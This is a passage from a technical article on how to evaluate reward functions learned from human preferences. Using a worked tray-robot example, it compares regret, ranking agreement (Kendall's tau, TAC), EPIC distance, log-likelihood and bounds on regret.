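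Their experiment also shows how to use regret to measure one teacher's contribution when a robot has several. Each of 101 participants took turns teaching the robot with a simulated co-teacher, whose lessons they couldn't see. In some sessions the robot began each of the participant's rounds by showing something it had already learned, chosen either to summarize its belief or to correct the participant's likely misconceptions about that belief. Mirenzi and Admoni added up the falls in expected regret during the participant's own rounds. By this measure the corrections were hardly better than the summaries (p = 0.476), although they led to a higher final alignment (p = 0.018). Final alignment also includes what the robot learned in the co-teacher's rounds, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason the results differ.

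### Errors made by the planner

The formula for regret assumes that the planner finds the best trajectory for any weights. With five trajectories, the planner can check them all. In Driver, where ten numbers determine a trajectory, Wilde and colleagues used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer that improves a candidate solution step by step, and found that it could return suboptimal paths.

These errors can make the measured regret too high or too low. Suppose the tray robot's planner gets stuck on T when it plans with the true weights. The benchmark drops from 10 to 3, so the near estimate's measured regret is 8 instead of 15, and the far estimate's is −7. Negative regret is impossible if the planner works, so it clearly shows that the benchmark is wrong. An error in planning with the learned weights can be harder to spot. F lies far from the other trajectories in feature space, and a planner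 that only searches near its starting point could miss it. It would then return S for the near estimate, and the measured regret would be 0 instead of 15, which would hide the error in the weights.

To reduce such errors, Wilde and colleagues sampled a set of paths in advance. Whenever the optimizer returned a path for some weights, they compared it with every path in the set and used the best one under those weights. The comparison is fast because scoring a stored path takes only a dot product. Adding the paths found for every learner to the set before looking up the true optimum also rules out negative regret. But the set doesn't help find a route like F if nobody sampled it.

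Another check needs no extra planning. Under the learned weights, ξ̂ should score at least as high as ξ*, since the planner could have chosen ξ*. For example, if the planner returned T for the near estimate, T would score 1 and S would score 3, so the planner would have failed. Passing the check doesn't prove that the planner succeeded, as the missed F shows.

In the same paper, a mobile robot moved between fixed points on a grid-like network of paths. Its planner could always find the best path, so any regret in that experiment came from the weights. Even a perfect planner has to break ties, however. The learned weights (−1, 1) give S, T, U and V the same reward, and the regret is 0, 7, 14 or 21 depending on which one the planner returns. Reporting the average or worst regret among the tied options prevents a lucky tie-break from making the result look better.

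### Failed training runs

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because the planner learns its policy by trial and error, and different random seeds can lead to very different policies. If the policy trained on a learned reward does badly, the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed. Gleave and colleagues called the second case a false negative, and Skalse and colleagues raised the same objection to evaluating rewards through trained policies.

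An experiment by Gleave and colleagues shows how much imperfect training can affect measured regret. In a simulation where a point moves around a wall to a goal, they trained policies on the true reward and on a reward learned from preferences, then scored both with the true reward, averaging over nine seeds. In the original maze the true-reward policy scored −5.19 and the preference policy −5.57, a regret of 0.38. With the wall moved, the scores were −6.59 and −5.04, a regret of −1.55. With perfect training, no policy could outscore the one trained on the true reward, so at least some of the 1.55 gap is an effect of training. That gap is about four times the regret in the original maze, which makes it hard to tell how much of the 0.38 is due to the learned reward.

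Regret also depends on which policy the experimenter scores. Many methods train a policy while they are still learning the reward, and use its behavior to produce the next comparisons. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2023) compared this policy with new ones trained from scratch on the finished reward. The rewards were neural networks, which can go wrong in more ways than a weighted sum of a few features. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training the original policy for longer raised its true return but lowered that of the new policies, so regret would fall for the original policy and rise for the new ones.

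McKinney and colleagues suspected that the longer-trained policy produced mostly good behavior to compare, so the reward model had too little data on the progression from bad behavior to good. The HalfCheetah result doesn't rule out that the new policies simply trained badly. A smaller experiment, with two rooms and a reward for staying in one of them, avoids this ambiguity because the group calculated the new policy directly from the learned reward instead of training it. With a single neural network as the reward model, some of the new policies still earned almost no true reward, so the learned reward was at fault. Averaging five networks removed these failures but barely changed the return of the policy trained alongside the reward.

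## Measuring agreement in how trajectories are ranked

Ranking agreement uses a whole set of trajectories and needs no planner, whereas regret depends on the one trajectory the robot picks and on a planner that can find it. The experimenter fixes the set, ranks it by true reward and again by learned reward, and counts the pairs of trajectories that both rankings put in the same order. With a weighted-sum reward, scoring each trajectory takes one dot product, so large sets need little computation. For their 2021 driving simulations, Wilde and colleagues stored 200 trajectories to build questions from, and a set of that size contains 19,900 pairs.

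### Pair accuracy and Kendall's tau

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs that the learned and true rewards order alike. Kendall's tau (τ) subtracts the share that they order oppositely:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where n is the number of trajectories, C the number of pairs in the same order and D the number in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and a learner that orders each pair by coin flip averages 0. Without ties, τ = 2 × accuracy − 1, so the two measures carry the same information.

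The tray robot's five trajectories make ten pairs.

| Weights | Order from best to worst | Pairs in the true order | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, (3, 4) | S, T, U, F, V | 10 | 1 |
| Near estimate, (1, 1) | F, S, T, U, V | 7 | 0.4 |
| Far estimate, (−1, 3) | S, T, U, V, F | 9 | 0.8 |

All the ranking errors involve F. The near estimate ranks F above S, T and U, although the user prefers all three to F. The far estimate makes one error, ranking F below V. The far estimate is therefore better by ranking agreement, as it was by regret but not by alignment.

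Tau gives every misordered pair the same weight. The user prefers S to F by 15 units of reward and U to F by only 1, yet misordering either pair lowers the near estimate's tau by the same amount. The U–F pair hardly matters to the user, while the S–F pair determines which route the robot takes.

### From alignment to misordered pairs

Under one assumption, alignment determines the share of misordered pairs. For two trajectories A and B, let δ = φ(A) − φ(B) be the difference between their features. The user prefers A when w* · δ is positive, and the learned weights favor A when ŵ · δ is positive. Both signs depend only on the part of δ that lies in the plane spanned by the two weight vectors.

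Now turn δ through a full circle in the plane. The sign of w* · δ flips at the two directions perpendicular to w*, and the sign of ŵ · δ flips at the two directions perpendicular to ŵ. The flips for one vector come an angle θ away from the flips for the other, where θ is the angular error. The signs therefore disagree in two opposite wedges, each of width θ. If δ is equally likely to point in any direction, then

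share of pairs misordered = 2θ / 2π = θ/π,

and τ = 1 − 2θ/π. This derivation is the author's own, though the geometry is standard.

| Alignment | Angular error | Pairs misordered | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 14% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 10% | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% | 0.97 |

A learner with an alignment of 0.95 still gets about one comparison in ten wrong. This conversion from alignment to error rate doesn't depend on the number of features, so it applies equally to Driver's four features and a robot with fifteen.

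The formula fails for the tray robot because the tray's feature differences do have preferred directions. It predicts that the near estimate misorders 4.5% of pairs and the far estimate 31%, but the actual figures are 30% and 10%. Six of the ten pairs compare S, T, U and V with each other, and those differences all point along the diagonal (1, 1). Any estimate whose two weights have a positive sum orders all six correctly.

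The other four pairs trade time for clearance. Compared with S, F saves 19 more units of time and gives up 18 of clearance, a ratio of 1.06. The ratio is 1.18 against T, 1.31 against U and 1.47 against V. The user accepts the trade only when the ratio is above 4/3, but under the near estimate any ratio above 1 is enough. The range from 1 to 4/3 is narrow, which is why the near estimate's alignment is so high, but three of the four ratios fall inside it, so the near estimate ranks those pairs wrongly. The far estimate ranks F below all four, so its only mistake is placing V above F.

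### Weighting the cosine by the feature covariance

The correlation between learned and true rewards takes these preferred directions into account. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features over the set. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries describe how the features vary together. The variance of the true reward over the set is then w*ᵀΣw*, the variance of the learned reward is ŵᵀΣŵ, and their covariance is w*ᵀΣŵ. The correlation is

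ρ = w*ᵀΣŵ / √((w*ᵀΣw*)(ŵᵀΣŵ)).

This is the alignment formula with Σ inserted into every product. The author derived it from the definition of correlation. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Σ cancels and ρ equals the alignment m. Unlike alignment, correlation and regret don't depend on the units of the features.

Over the five tray trajectories, time has a variance of 68.2, clearance has a variance of 44.6, and their covariance is −53.1. The near estimate has a ρ of 0.60 and the far estimate has a ρ of 0.32, whatever units the features are in. Standardizing the features, as described earlier, gave alignments of 0.990 and 0.418. It equalized the variances but ignored the correlation between time and clearance, which is −0.96 because F is extreme on both.

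On the same five trajectories, the correlation is higher for the near estimate, but tau is higher for the far estimate. The correlation depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Under the far estimate, F scores −72 and the next-lowest trajectory −5, so F accounts for most of the spread in the learned rewards, although its true reward of −5 is unremarkable. Tau depends only on the order, in which F is one place too low.

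If the features are normally distributed, the share of misordered pairs is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. This is the earlier result with a weighted angle in place of θ. The formula gives 30% for the near estimate, which matches the observed share, and 40% for the far estimate, which is four times the observed share. Five trajectories with one outlier are far from normally distributed, so the match for the near estimate is a coincidence.

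In the synthetic experiment of *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), the learner's queries used trajectories with 15 independent, normally distributed features, for which the share of misordered pairs is exactly θ/π. The test trajectories came from a different domain, in which ten of the features took values very close to −1 or 1. Those features still have a mean of 0 and a variance of about 1, so ρ equals the alignment in both domains. In the test domain, however, the share of misordered pairs can differ from θ/π, because two trajectories either nearly match or differ by about 2 in each of the ten features.

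### Distances between reward functions

The published measure closest to the weighted cosine is Episode Return Correlation (ERC), which Gleave and colleagues used as a baseline. It correlates the total rewards that two reward functions give to the same trajectories, then converts the correlation ρ to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1 and 1 for a correlation of −1. For a weighted-sum reward, the distance can be computed from the ρ above, and the near and far estimates are 0.45 and 0.58 from the truth.

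Potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves the best behavior the same, can distort ERC. Shaping assigns a value Φ to each state. It adds a state's value, slightly discounted, to the reward when the robot enters that state and subtracts the value when the robot leaves. Over a long run, nearly everything cancels except the value of the starting state. If trajectories start in different states, these remaining values can push ERC toward 0 or toward 1 for any two rewards.

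Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) to avoid this. It works on single transitions, in which the robot is in state s, takes action a and lands in state s′. Each reward function first goes through a formula that cancels any shaping:

processed reward = R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM₀,

where γ is the discount factor, M(x) is the average reward for leaving state x by a random action and landing in a random state, and M₀ is the average of M over random starting states. If shaping adds a bonus for arriving in s′, it also lowers the average reward for leaving s′, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then correlates the two processed rewards over a set of transitions and converts the correlation to a distance as ERC does.

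A small EPIC distance limits regret. For an environment with finitely many states, Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and K grows when the optimal policies visit transitions that are rare in the comparison set. The guarantee is loose. With K at its minimum of 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of size 1, a distance of 0.05 still allows a regret of 80, and a robot that earned 1 on every step would collect only 100 in total. There is no guarantee in the other direction, because a large distance can go with no regret at all.

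EPIC needs a reward for every transition, which many preference experiments don't have. Ellis and colleagues left it out of their synthetic experiment because each trajectory there was only a list of feature values. EPIC also draws states at random, so it evaluates the reward on moves that no robot could make, such as jumping across the room in one step. A learned reward has not been trained on such moves and can give them arbitrary values. Wulfe, Balakrishna and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that this can make EPIC ineffective. Their alternative, DARD, uses an approximate model of how the environment moves from state to state, so it evaluates rewards only on transitions close to the training data.

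### How the choice of trajectories changes the score

All these measures depend on which trajectories the experimenter compares. Depending on the set, either of the tray robot's two learners can win, or they can tie. In the last row of the next table, the set also includes three poor routes that continue the line from S to V, each worse than the one before by one unit on both features.

| Trajectories in the set | τ, near estimate | τ, far estimate |
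|---|---|---|
| S, T, U, V | 1 | 1 |
| S, V, F | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| S, T, U, V, F | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| S, T, U, V, F and three routes worse than V | 0.79 | 0.71 |

The user prefers F to each of the three added routes. The near estimate also ranks F above all three, but the far estimate gets all three pairs wrong. Adding the routes reverses which learner has the higher tau, even though nobody would want the robot to take them and the learners' regrets stay at 15 and 0.

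Counting pairs shows how far tau and regret can drift apart (both results are the author's own). Suppose a learner ranks n trajectories perfectly, except that it moves the worst one to the top. That trajectory is now in the wrong order with each of the other n − 1, which is a share 2/n of all pairs, so

τ = 1 − 4/n.

With 200 trajectories, tau is 0.98 and pair accuracy is 99%, yet the robot chooses the worst trajectory. Small errors in the weights can produce this ranking. If F saved 41 units of time and lost 36 of clearance, its true reward would be −21, the lowest of the five, but its reward under the near estimate would be 5, the highest.

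Now suppose instead that the learner gets the best trajectory right and reverses all the others. Only the n − 1 pairs that include the best one come out correctly, so

τ = 4/n − 1.

With 200 trajectories that is −0.98, and the regret is zero.

Gleave and colleagues gave a three-item example of this second kind. A user likes apricots, tolerates plums and abhors durians, but the learned reward ranks apricots first, durians second and plums last, so tau is 1/3. A shopping robot with this reward buys apricots and has no regret until the shop runs out of them, then buys durians. The reversed pair lowers tau even if the best option never runs out, in which case the mistake has no consequences.

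Random actions are an easy way to generate test trajectories, but most of the resulting trajectories are uninteresting. In Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, most random trajectories in Driver had the car moving forward and backward. In Tosser, where a simulated robot must hit a falling capsule into a basket, the robot usually missed the capsule. The researchers filtered their test sets with Poisson disk sampling, which rejects a trajectory if its features are too close to those of one already in the set.

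The group also had to choose how many trajectories to keep. It warned that a very small test set makes the results noisy, while a very large one fills up with dull trajectories again. A learner that asks random questions can then appear to match or beat one that picks its questions carefully, because the random questions were mostly about the same dull behavior.

Some measures are more sensitive to the set than others. In the maze experiment described earlier, Gleave and colleagues compared the reward learned from preferences with the true one, using data from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture of the two. The ERC distance was 0.015 with the random data, 0.180 with the expert data and 0.008 with the mixture, while the EPIC distance stayed between 0.033 and 0.054. Most transitions in the expert data lie at or near the goal, so they provide little information about the learned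 reward in the rest of the maze.

### Log-likelihood and the ρ-projection

Pair accuracy ignores how confident the learner is. Log-likelihood on held-out comparisons includes it. The experimenter keeps back some answers that the learner never sees, computes the probability that the learned weights assign to each one under a choice model, and adds up the logarithms:

log-likelihood = Σ log P(answer | ŵ).

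The score is 0 if the learner predicts every answer correctly and with certainty, and falls as the predictions get worse. A learner that gives every answer a probability of one half scores −0.69 per question, which is a useful baseline.

We can treat the tray robot's ten pairs as held-out questions that the user answers without error. The logistic model needs a noise setting, β, which multiplies the rewards.

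| Noise setting | Near estimate | Far estimate | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −9.8 | −67.4 | −6.9 |
| β = 0.02 | −6.8 | −6.2 | −6.9 |

At β = 1 the far estimate scores very poorly, even though it gets nine of ten pairs right. It gives V a reward 67 higher than F's, so it assigns almost zero probability to the user's choice of F over V, and this one answer lowers its score by 67 points. At β = 0.02 the same gap shrinks to 1.34, the probability of the answer rises to 21%, and the far estimate scores higher than the other learner. Neither learner's ranking has changed, so the assumed noise level alone determines which one scores higher.

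In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Wilde and colleagues pointed out that if the model assumes very noisy answers, wrong predictions lower the log-likelihood only slightly, so it is high for reasons unrelated to learning. They also noted that log-likelihood can't be interpreted directly the way relative reward can, so it is better suited to comparing methods than to describing a single one.

Their formula averages the probability of the answers over the posterior before taking the logarithm, which softens the penalty for a few bad samples. With β = 1, a posterior split evenly between the near and far estimates would score −10.5, only 0.7 below the near estimate alone. The far half adds almost nothing to the average probability, so the average is about half what the near estimate alone would give.

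The ρ-projection also turns rewards into probabilities, but over the whole set at once. (Its name has nothing to do with the correlation ρ.) *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) introduced it for learning rewards from demonstrations, as a way to map all rewards that lead to the same policy to a single point. In the version that Ellis and colleagues used, each trajectory's entry is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials over the set:

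ρ(R) = [exp R(ξ₁), …, exp R(ξ_N)] / Σ exp R(ξᵢ).

The disagreement between two reward functions is the straight-line distance between their two vectors, which can't exceed √2, about 1.41.

Under the tray user's true weights, S gets 99.9% of the probability. It gets 86% under the far estimate and 26% under the near estimate, which puts 70% on F. The far estimate's distance to the truth is 0.18, and the near estimate's is 1.02. Because of the exponential, this measure depends almost entirely on the best trajectories, so it behaves more like regret than like tau, and the far estimate's mistake about F and V barely affects it. Like log-likelihood, it depends on the length of the weight vectors. Shrinking both vectors spreads the probability more evenly and brings any two rewards closer together.

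### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replaced the true reward with a person's own comparisons. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) is Kendall's tau between the person's preferences and the order that a reward function implies, in a version called tau-b that allows for ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

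P is the number of pairs ordered the same way by the reward function and the person, and Q is the number ordered in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person.

The learned weights (−1, 1) give S, T, U and V the same reward and F a much lower one. This ranking agrees with the tray user's preferences on three pairs (F below S, T and U), so P = 3, and disagrees on one (F below V), so Q = 1. The other six pairs are tied only in the learned ranking, so X₀ = 6 and Y₀ = 0. The coefficient is 2/√(10 × 4) = 0.32. The simple formula would give 0.2 if the six ties counted as neither right nor wrong.

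The coefficient uses only the pairs that the person compared, so the person doesn't have to rank the whole set. Suppose someone prefers trajectory A to C and B to C, but never compares A with B. A reward function that agrees with one of these preferences and disagrees with the other gets a coefficient of 0.

The person can also compare gambles. One of the paper's examples is a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, with rewards of 10, 0 and −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than the 0 for staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. If the reward for a crash were −500, the three trajectories would rank in the same order, but the gamble would be worth −41 and rank below parking. Comparisons between gambles can therefore expose a badly sized penalty that comparisons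 between single trajectories would miss.

Multiplying a reward function by a positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential shaping also leaves it unchanged if all the trajectories or gambles start from the same distribution of states.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people by having eleven reinforcement learning practitioners choose between ready-made reward functions for a small grid task. With the coefficient, the practitioners picked rewards that produced good policies 41% more often than when they saw the reward functions alone, and 82% preferred having it.

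Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander by hand. One of the paper's authors played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip, and six of them also saw the coefficient. The policies trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042). The other five already had the information needed to check each pair, so the benefit apparently came from having a single score for all the pairs. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were small and the standard errors were near 0.2.

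The same paper introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient. Plain tau is no use for training a reward model by gradient descent, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order and the score doesn't move. Soft-TAC replaces each right-or-wrong count with a gradual one:

Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂)),

where G₁ and G₂ are the learned rewards of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if the person prefers the second. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. As α grows it turns into a sharp step, and Soft-TAC becomes the ordinary coefficient.

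On the tray pairs with α = 1, the near estimate has a Soft-TAC of 0.41 and the far estimate 0.79, almost the same as their taus. With α = 0.1 the scores drop to 0.16 and 0.39. Doubling the learned weights has the same effect as doubling α, so Soft-TAC, unlike tau, depends on the length of the weight vector. This makes it awkward for reporting results. It suits its purpose as a training objective, because one confident mistake can lower the score by only a limited amount, whereas a single pair lowered the far estimate's log-likelihood by 67 points.

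### Scoring with real people

Most robots will learn from people whose true weights nobody knows, so alignment and regret can't be computed. Pair accuracy, log-likelihood and TAC require only a person's answers to a set of comparisons, so the experimenter can ask some extra questions, withhold them from the learner, and score its predictions against the answers.

EPIC and the ρ-projection don't transfer so easily, since both require a second reward function to compare with. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) made this objection to EPIC, noting that people turn to reward learning precisely when they can't write down the true reward. For benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues proposed working around this by training a stand-in reward on a large amount of human data and measuring the distance to that. If the stand-in is within a distance ε of the true reward, the measured distance is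 off by at most ε, but nobody can check ε without the true reward.

Accuracy measured on a person's real answers depends on how noisy those answers are. If the learned weights order 90% of pairs correctly and the person randomly answers against their own preferences 5% of the time, the measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%, and even a perfect learner scores only 95%. If the person errs 25% of the time, a learner that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70% and one that is right on 70% scores 60%, which halves the difference between them. Simulations can avoid the problem by storing error-free answers for testing, as Bıyık and Huynh's group did. Ellis and colleagues set the noise of their simulated users so that about 95% of answers matched the true reward.

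Log-likelihood also requires the experimenter to assume a noise level. After pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues assumed a slider error with a standard deviation of 0.35, on a scale from −1 to 1, for their two studies with people, compared with 0.1 in their simulations. They took the high value as a sign that their model of how people use a slider might be inaccurate. Reporting log-likelihood at several noise levels can show whether the order of the methods changes, as it did for the tray robot.

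The validation questions matter as much as the noise. Ellis and colleagues argued that they should represent the environment where the robot will work. If a person answers questions about a simulator but the reward will be used on a real robot, the test pairs should be real robot trajectories. The form of the question can matter too. Wilde and colleagues compared learning from slider answers with learning from a choice of A, B or "about equal" in two studies, with 18 and 14 participants. Each participant answered ten validation questions, all with the slider. Slider learning gave a higher log-likelihood in both studies (p < 0.001), but participants did not rate its final trajectories significantly better. An appendix repeated the scoring with both kinds of question, which is a sensible check when the test uses the same format as one of the methods.

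Bıyık and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and behavior when ten people taught a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf. Each person privately scored eight targets and answered 15 questions comparing pairs of shots for each of three learners, plus five random questions for the test. A flexible model that chose its own questions predicted 74% of the test answers, and people rated the robot's best shot under that model 6.9 out of 9. A weighted-sum model that chose its own questions and a flexible model with random questions both predicted 62%, but their best shots were rated 3.4 and 5.1 respectively. With five test questions per person the accuracies are rough, and random pairs of shots seldom include the one that the robot would choose to play. A weighted sum of speed and angle always puts the best shot at an extreme of the robot's range, so the robot cannot aim for a target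 in the middle, however well the model predicts the other comparisons.

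## High alignment with poor behavior

Although the near estimate is only 8.1° from the tray user's true weights, a robot that follows it has a regret of 15. The robot has only slightly misjudged how much time a unit of clearance is worth, but the resulting regret also depends on how many units it can trade. By taking F instead of S, it trades 18 units of clearance for 19 of time.

### A limit on regret

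Let δ = φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂) be the features of the best trajectory minus those of the chosen one, so that regret is w* · δ. The robot chose ξ̂, so ξ̂ scores at least as high as ξ* under the learned weights, and ŵ · δ can't be positive. For angular errors up to 90°, three steps turn this into a limit on regret (the derivation is the author's own):

1. Split the true weights into a part parallel to ŵ, of length ‖w*‖ cos θ, and a part perpendicular to ŵ, of length ‖w*‖ sin θ.
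2. The parallel part points the same way as ŵ, so its dot product with δ is zero or negative, and it can't add to the regret.
3. The dot product of the perpendicular part with δ is at most the product of their lengths.

Therefore

regret ≤ ‖w*‖ × sin θ × ‖φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂)‖.

For the near estimate, δ is (−19, 18), with length 26.2, and the limit is 5 × 0.141 × 26.2 = 18.5. The actual regret is 15. The perpendicular part of the true weights, (−0.5, 0.5), contributes 9.5 + 9 = 18.5. The parallel part, (3.5, 3.5), subtracts 3.5 because the near estimate scores F one unit higher than S instead of tying them.

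A robot's regret can reach the limit of 18.5. Suppose F saved 20.5 units of time and had a clearance of −17.5. The near estimate would then score F and S at 3 each, and the true reward of F would be −8.5. If the planner broke the tie in favor of F, the regret would be 18.5.

The next table gives sin θ for several alignments. The last column shows how far apart two trajectories must be before the tray user, whose weight vector has length 5, can lose 15 units of reward.

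| Alignment | Angular error | sin θ | Distance at which regret can reach 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 0.44 | 6.9 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.31 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 0.14 | 21 |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 0.045 | 67 |

Like the angular error, the limit falls slowly as alignment rises. To make the limit ten times smaller, the alignment must be a hundred times closer to 1.

The closest published result is a theorem in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021). The learner is given only a set of plausible cost vectors that contains the true one, and it acts on the vector whose largest angle to any of the others is smallest. If that angle, α, is below 90°, the learner's worst-case regret is at most sin α, on a scale where regret can't exceed 1. For some sets, no other way of choosing with the same information can guarantee less.

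### Tasks without a size limit

Wilde and Alonso-Mora proved a result that seems to contradict any such limit. For any alignment below 1, however close to 1, the difference in true reward between the best trajectory and the learned one is unbounded (Theorem 1). The same holds for mean squared weight error.

The theorem and the limit are compatible because the theorem lets the task vary. The tray example can be extended with a series of fast routes, each k times as far from S as F is, in the same direction. Such a route scores 3 + k under the near estimate, so it always ranks above S. Its true reward is 10 − 15k, so the regret is 15k, which grows without bound while the alignment stays at 0.990. The distance between the two trajectories grows at the same rate, so the limit, now 18.5k, still holds. With closer alignment, the task has to be larger before the loss becomes serious.

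Whether a real task can grow like this depends on its features. Driver's features are averages over the trajectory, and three of them are bounded. If the car's speed also stays between 0 and 2, no two trajectories are more than √7 ≈ 2.65 apart in the raw features. For a user with weights of length 1, an alignment of 0.99 then limits the regret to 0.37 on every road. Features that add up over the trajectory, such as path length or total jerk, have no such limit. A delivery that takes twice as long can double the distance between two trajectories in these features, and so double the possible regret.

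A lemma in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) gives a guarantee of this bounded kind for rules that make decisions such as who should receive a donated kidney. A rule's score is a weighted sum of utilities, one for each thing the person cares about. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and no utility differs by more than 1 between any two rules. If the absolute errors in the learned weights add up to ε (the L1 error), the rule that is best under the learned weights has a regret of at most 2ε. This is because a weight error of ε changes a rule's score by at most ε, so the learned weights can overrate the chosen rule by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε.

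The lemma's factor of 2 can be dropped. Each utility differs between the two rules by at most 1, so the weight errors can shift the difference in the rules' scores by at most ε, which therefore limits the regret (the author's own refinement). For the tray robot, dividing each feature by its range over the five trajectories (22 for time and 18 for clearance) and adjusting the weights to match gives true weights of (0.478, 0.522), a near estimate of (0.55, 0.45), and an ε of 0.143. In the original reward units, the lemma limits the regret to 39.6 and the refinement limits it to 19.8, while the actual regret is 15.

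An upper bound on feature distances limits only the absolute regret. If a task has only two trajectories and the robot picks the wrong one, the regret divided by the range of rewards is 1, even if the user hardly cares which one the robot takes.

### Round sets and sets with corners

Wilde and Alonso-Mora left open which kinds of features make the problem severe. Its severity depends largely on the shape of the set of feature vectors that the robot can reach.

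Suppose a robot arm places a cup anywhere on a round table of radius r, and the two features are the cup's coordinates. The reachable set is a disc, the two-dimensional case of a ball. If the true weights have length 1, the best spot lies on the rim in the direction of w*, and its reward is r plus a constant that depends on where the table stands. The robot puts the cup on the rim in the direction of ŵ instead, where the reward is r × m plus the same constant. The regret is the difference:

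regret = r(1 − m).

This argument is the author's own and holds for a ball in any number of dimensions, where alignment completely determines regret. Dividing regret by the range of rewards, 2r, gives (1 − m)/2, which is the rescaled weight error described earlier. If the tray robot could reach every point of a disc whose diameter is the distance from S to F, the near estimate would have a regret of 0.66 instead of 15.

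Stretching the ball weakens this link. For an ellipsoid, the set of vectors φ with φᵀΣ⁻¹φ ≤ 1 around some center, the same reasoning gives

regret = √(w*ᵀΣw*) × (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the weighted cosine from the previous section, with the ellipsoid's own matrix Σ in place of the feature covariance. Take an ellipse 26 units long in the direction that trades time for clearance and only 2 units wide. The near estimate still has an alignment of 0.990, but its ρ is 0.47 and its regret is 5.5, about 26% of the range. The boundary has no corners anywhere. The loss comes from the ellipse being long in exactly the direction in which the near estimate is wrong.

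With a finite list of trajectories, the outline of the reachable set is a polygon with the best candidates at its corners. Each corner is the best choice for a region of weights, so the robot's behavior changes only when the learned weights cross into another region. In the next table, the learned weight on time increases gradually while the weight on clearance stays at 4.

| Learned weights | Alignment | Route taken | Regret |
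|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | S | 0 |
| (3.75, 4) | 0.994 | S | 0 |
| (3.8, 4) | 0.993 | F | 15 |
| (4, 4) | 0.990 | F | 15 |

Regret jumps from 0 to 15 as alignment falls from 0.994 to 0.993, at an angular error of 6.6°. No threshold an experimenter would normally choose for "good" alignment would separate the second row from the third.

Jumps can also occur when the robot chooses from a continuous range of trajectories. Wilde and Alonso-Mora give the example of a robot passing an obstacle. Many weights lead to the same tightest path around one side. The planner switches to the other side only once the weight on path length is high enough, and then the whole path changes at once.

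### Why averages look better

Corners make regret unpredictable for one user, but averaging over many users smooths out the jumps. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith proved this in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) for linear programs, in which a planner minimizes a weighted sum over a set with flat sides and corners. A small error in the weights matters only if the true weights lie close to a border where the best corner changes. If the error has size ε, the share of cases close enough to a border is proportional to ε, and so is the loss in each of them, so the average regret is proportional to ε². They tested this on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, and measured exponents between 1.98 and 2.02.

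For two features there is an exact formula (also the author's own). Suppose the users' true weights have length 1 and are equally likely to point in any direction, and every learned vector is off by the same angle. Each side of the polygon then harms only the users whose weights point within that angle of the side's perpendicular, and on the wrong side of it. Adding up the losses gives

average regret = (P / 2π) × (1 − m),

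where P is the perimeter. This is the regret on a disc with the same perimeter, so on average the corners make no difference at all.

The five tray routes form a triangle with corners S, V and F and a perimeter of 57.0. Among users with weights of length 5 and an angular error of 8.1°, the average regret is 0.46. About 93% of them have no regret, and the remaining 7% have an average regret of 6.7. The tray user is in that 7%, with a regret of 15.

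Averaging over situations instead of users has a similar effect. *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits* (2026) studies problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action after seeing features of the situation. If those features are normally distributed, the average loss from a slightly wrong weight direction is at most a constant times 2(1 − m), the squared distance between the two unit weight vectors. This bound does not apply to a robot that works in the same few rooms every day, because its loss is not averaged over such a wide range of situations.

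Flanigan and Si measured average and worst-case regret in the same simulation. Their simulated people had five weights and were sometimes torn between two options or indifferent to both, but had to pick one anyway. The learner wrongly assumed they answered such questions in the usual noisy way.

| How people answered when undecided | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
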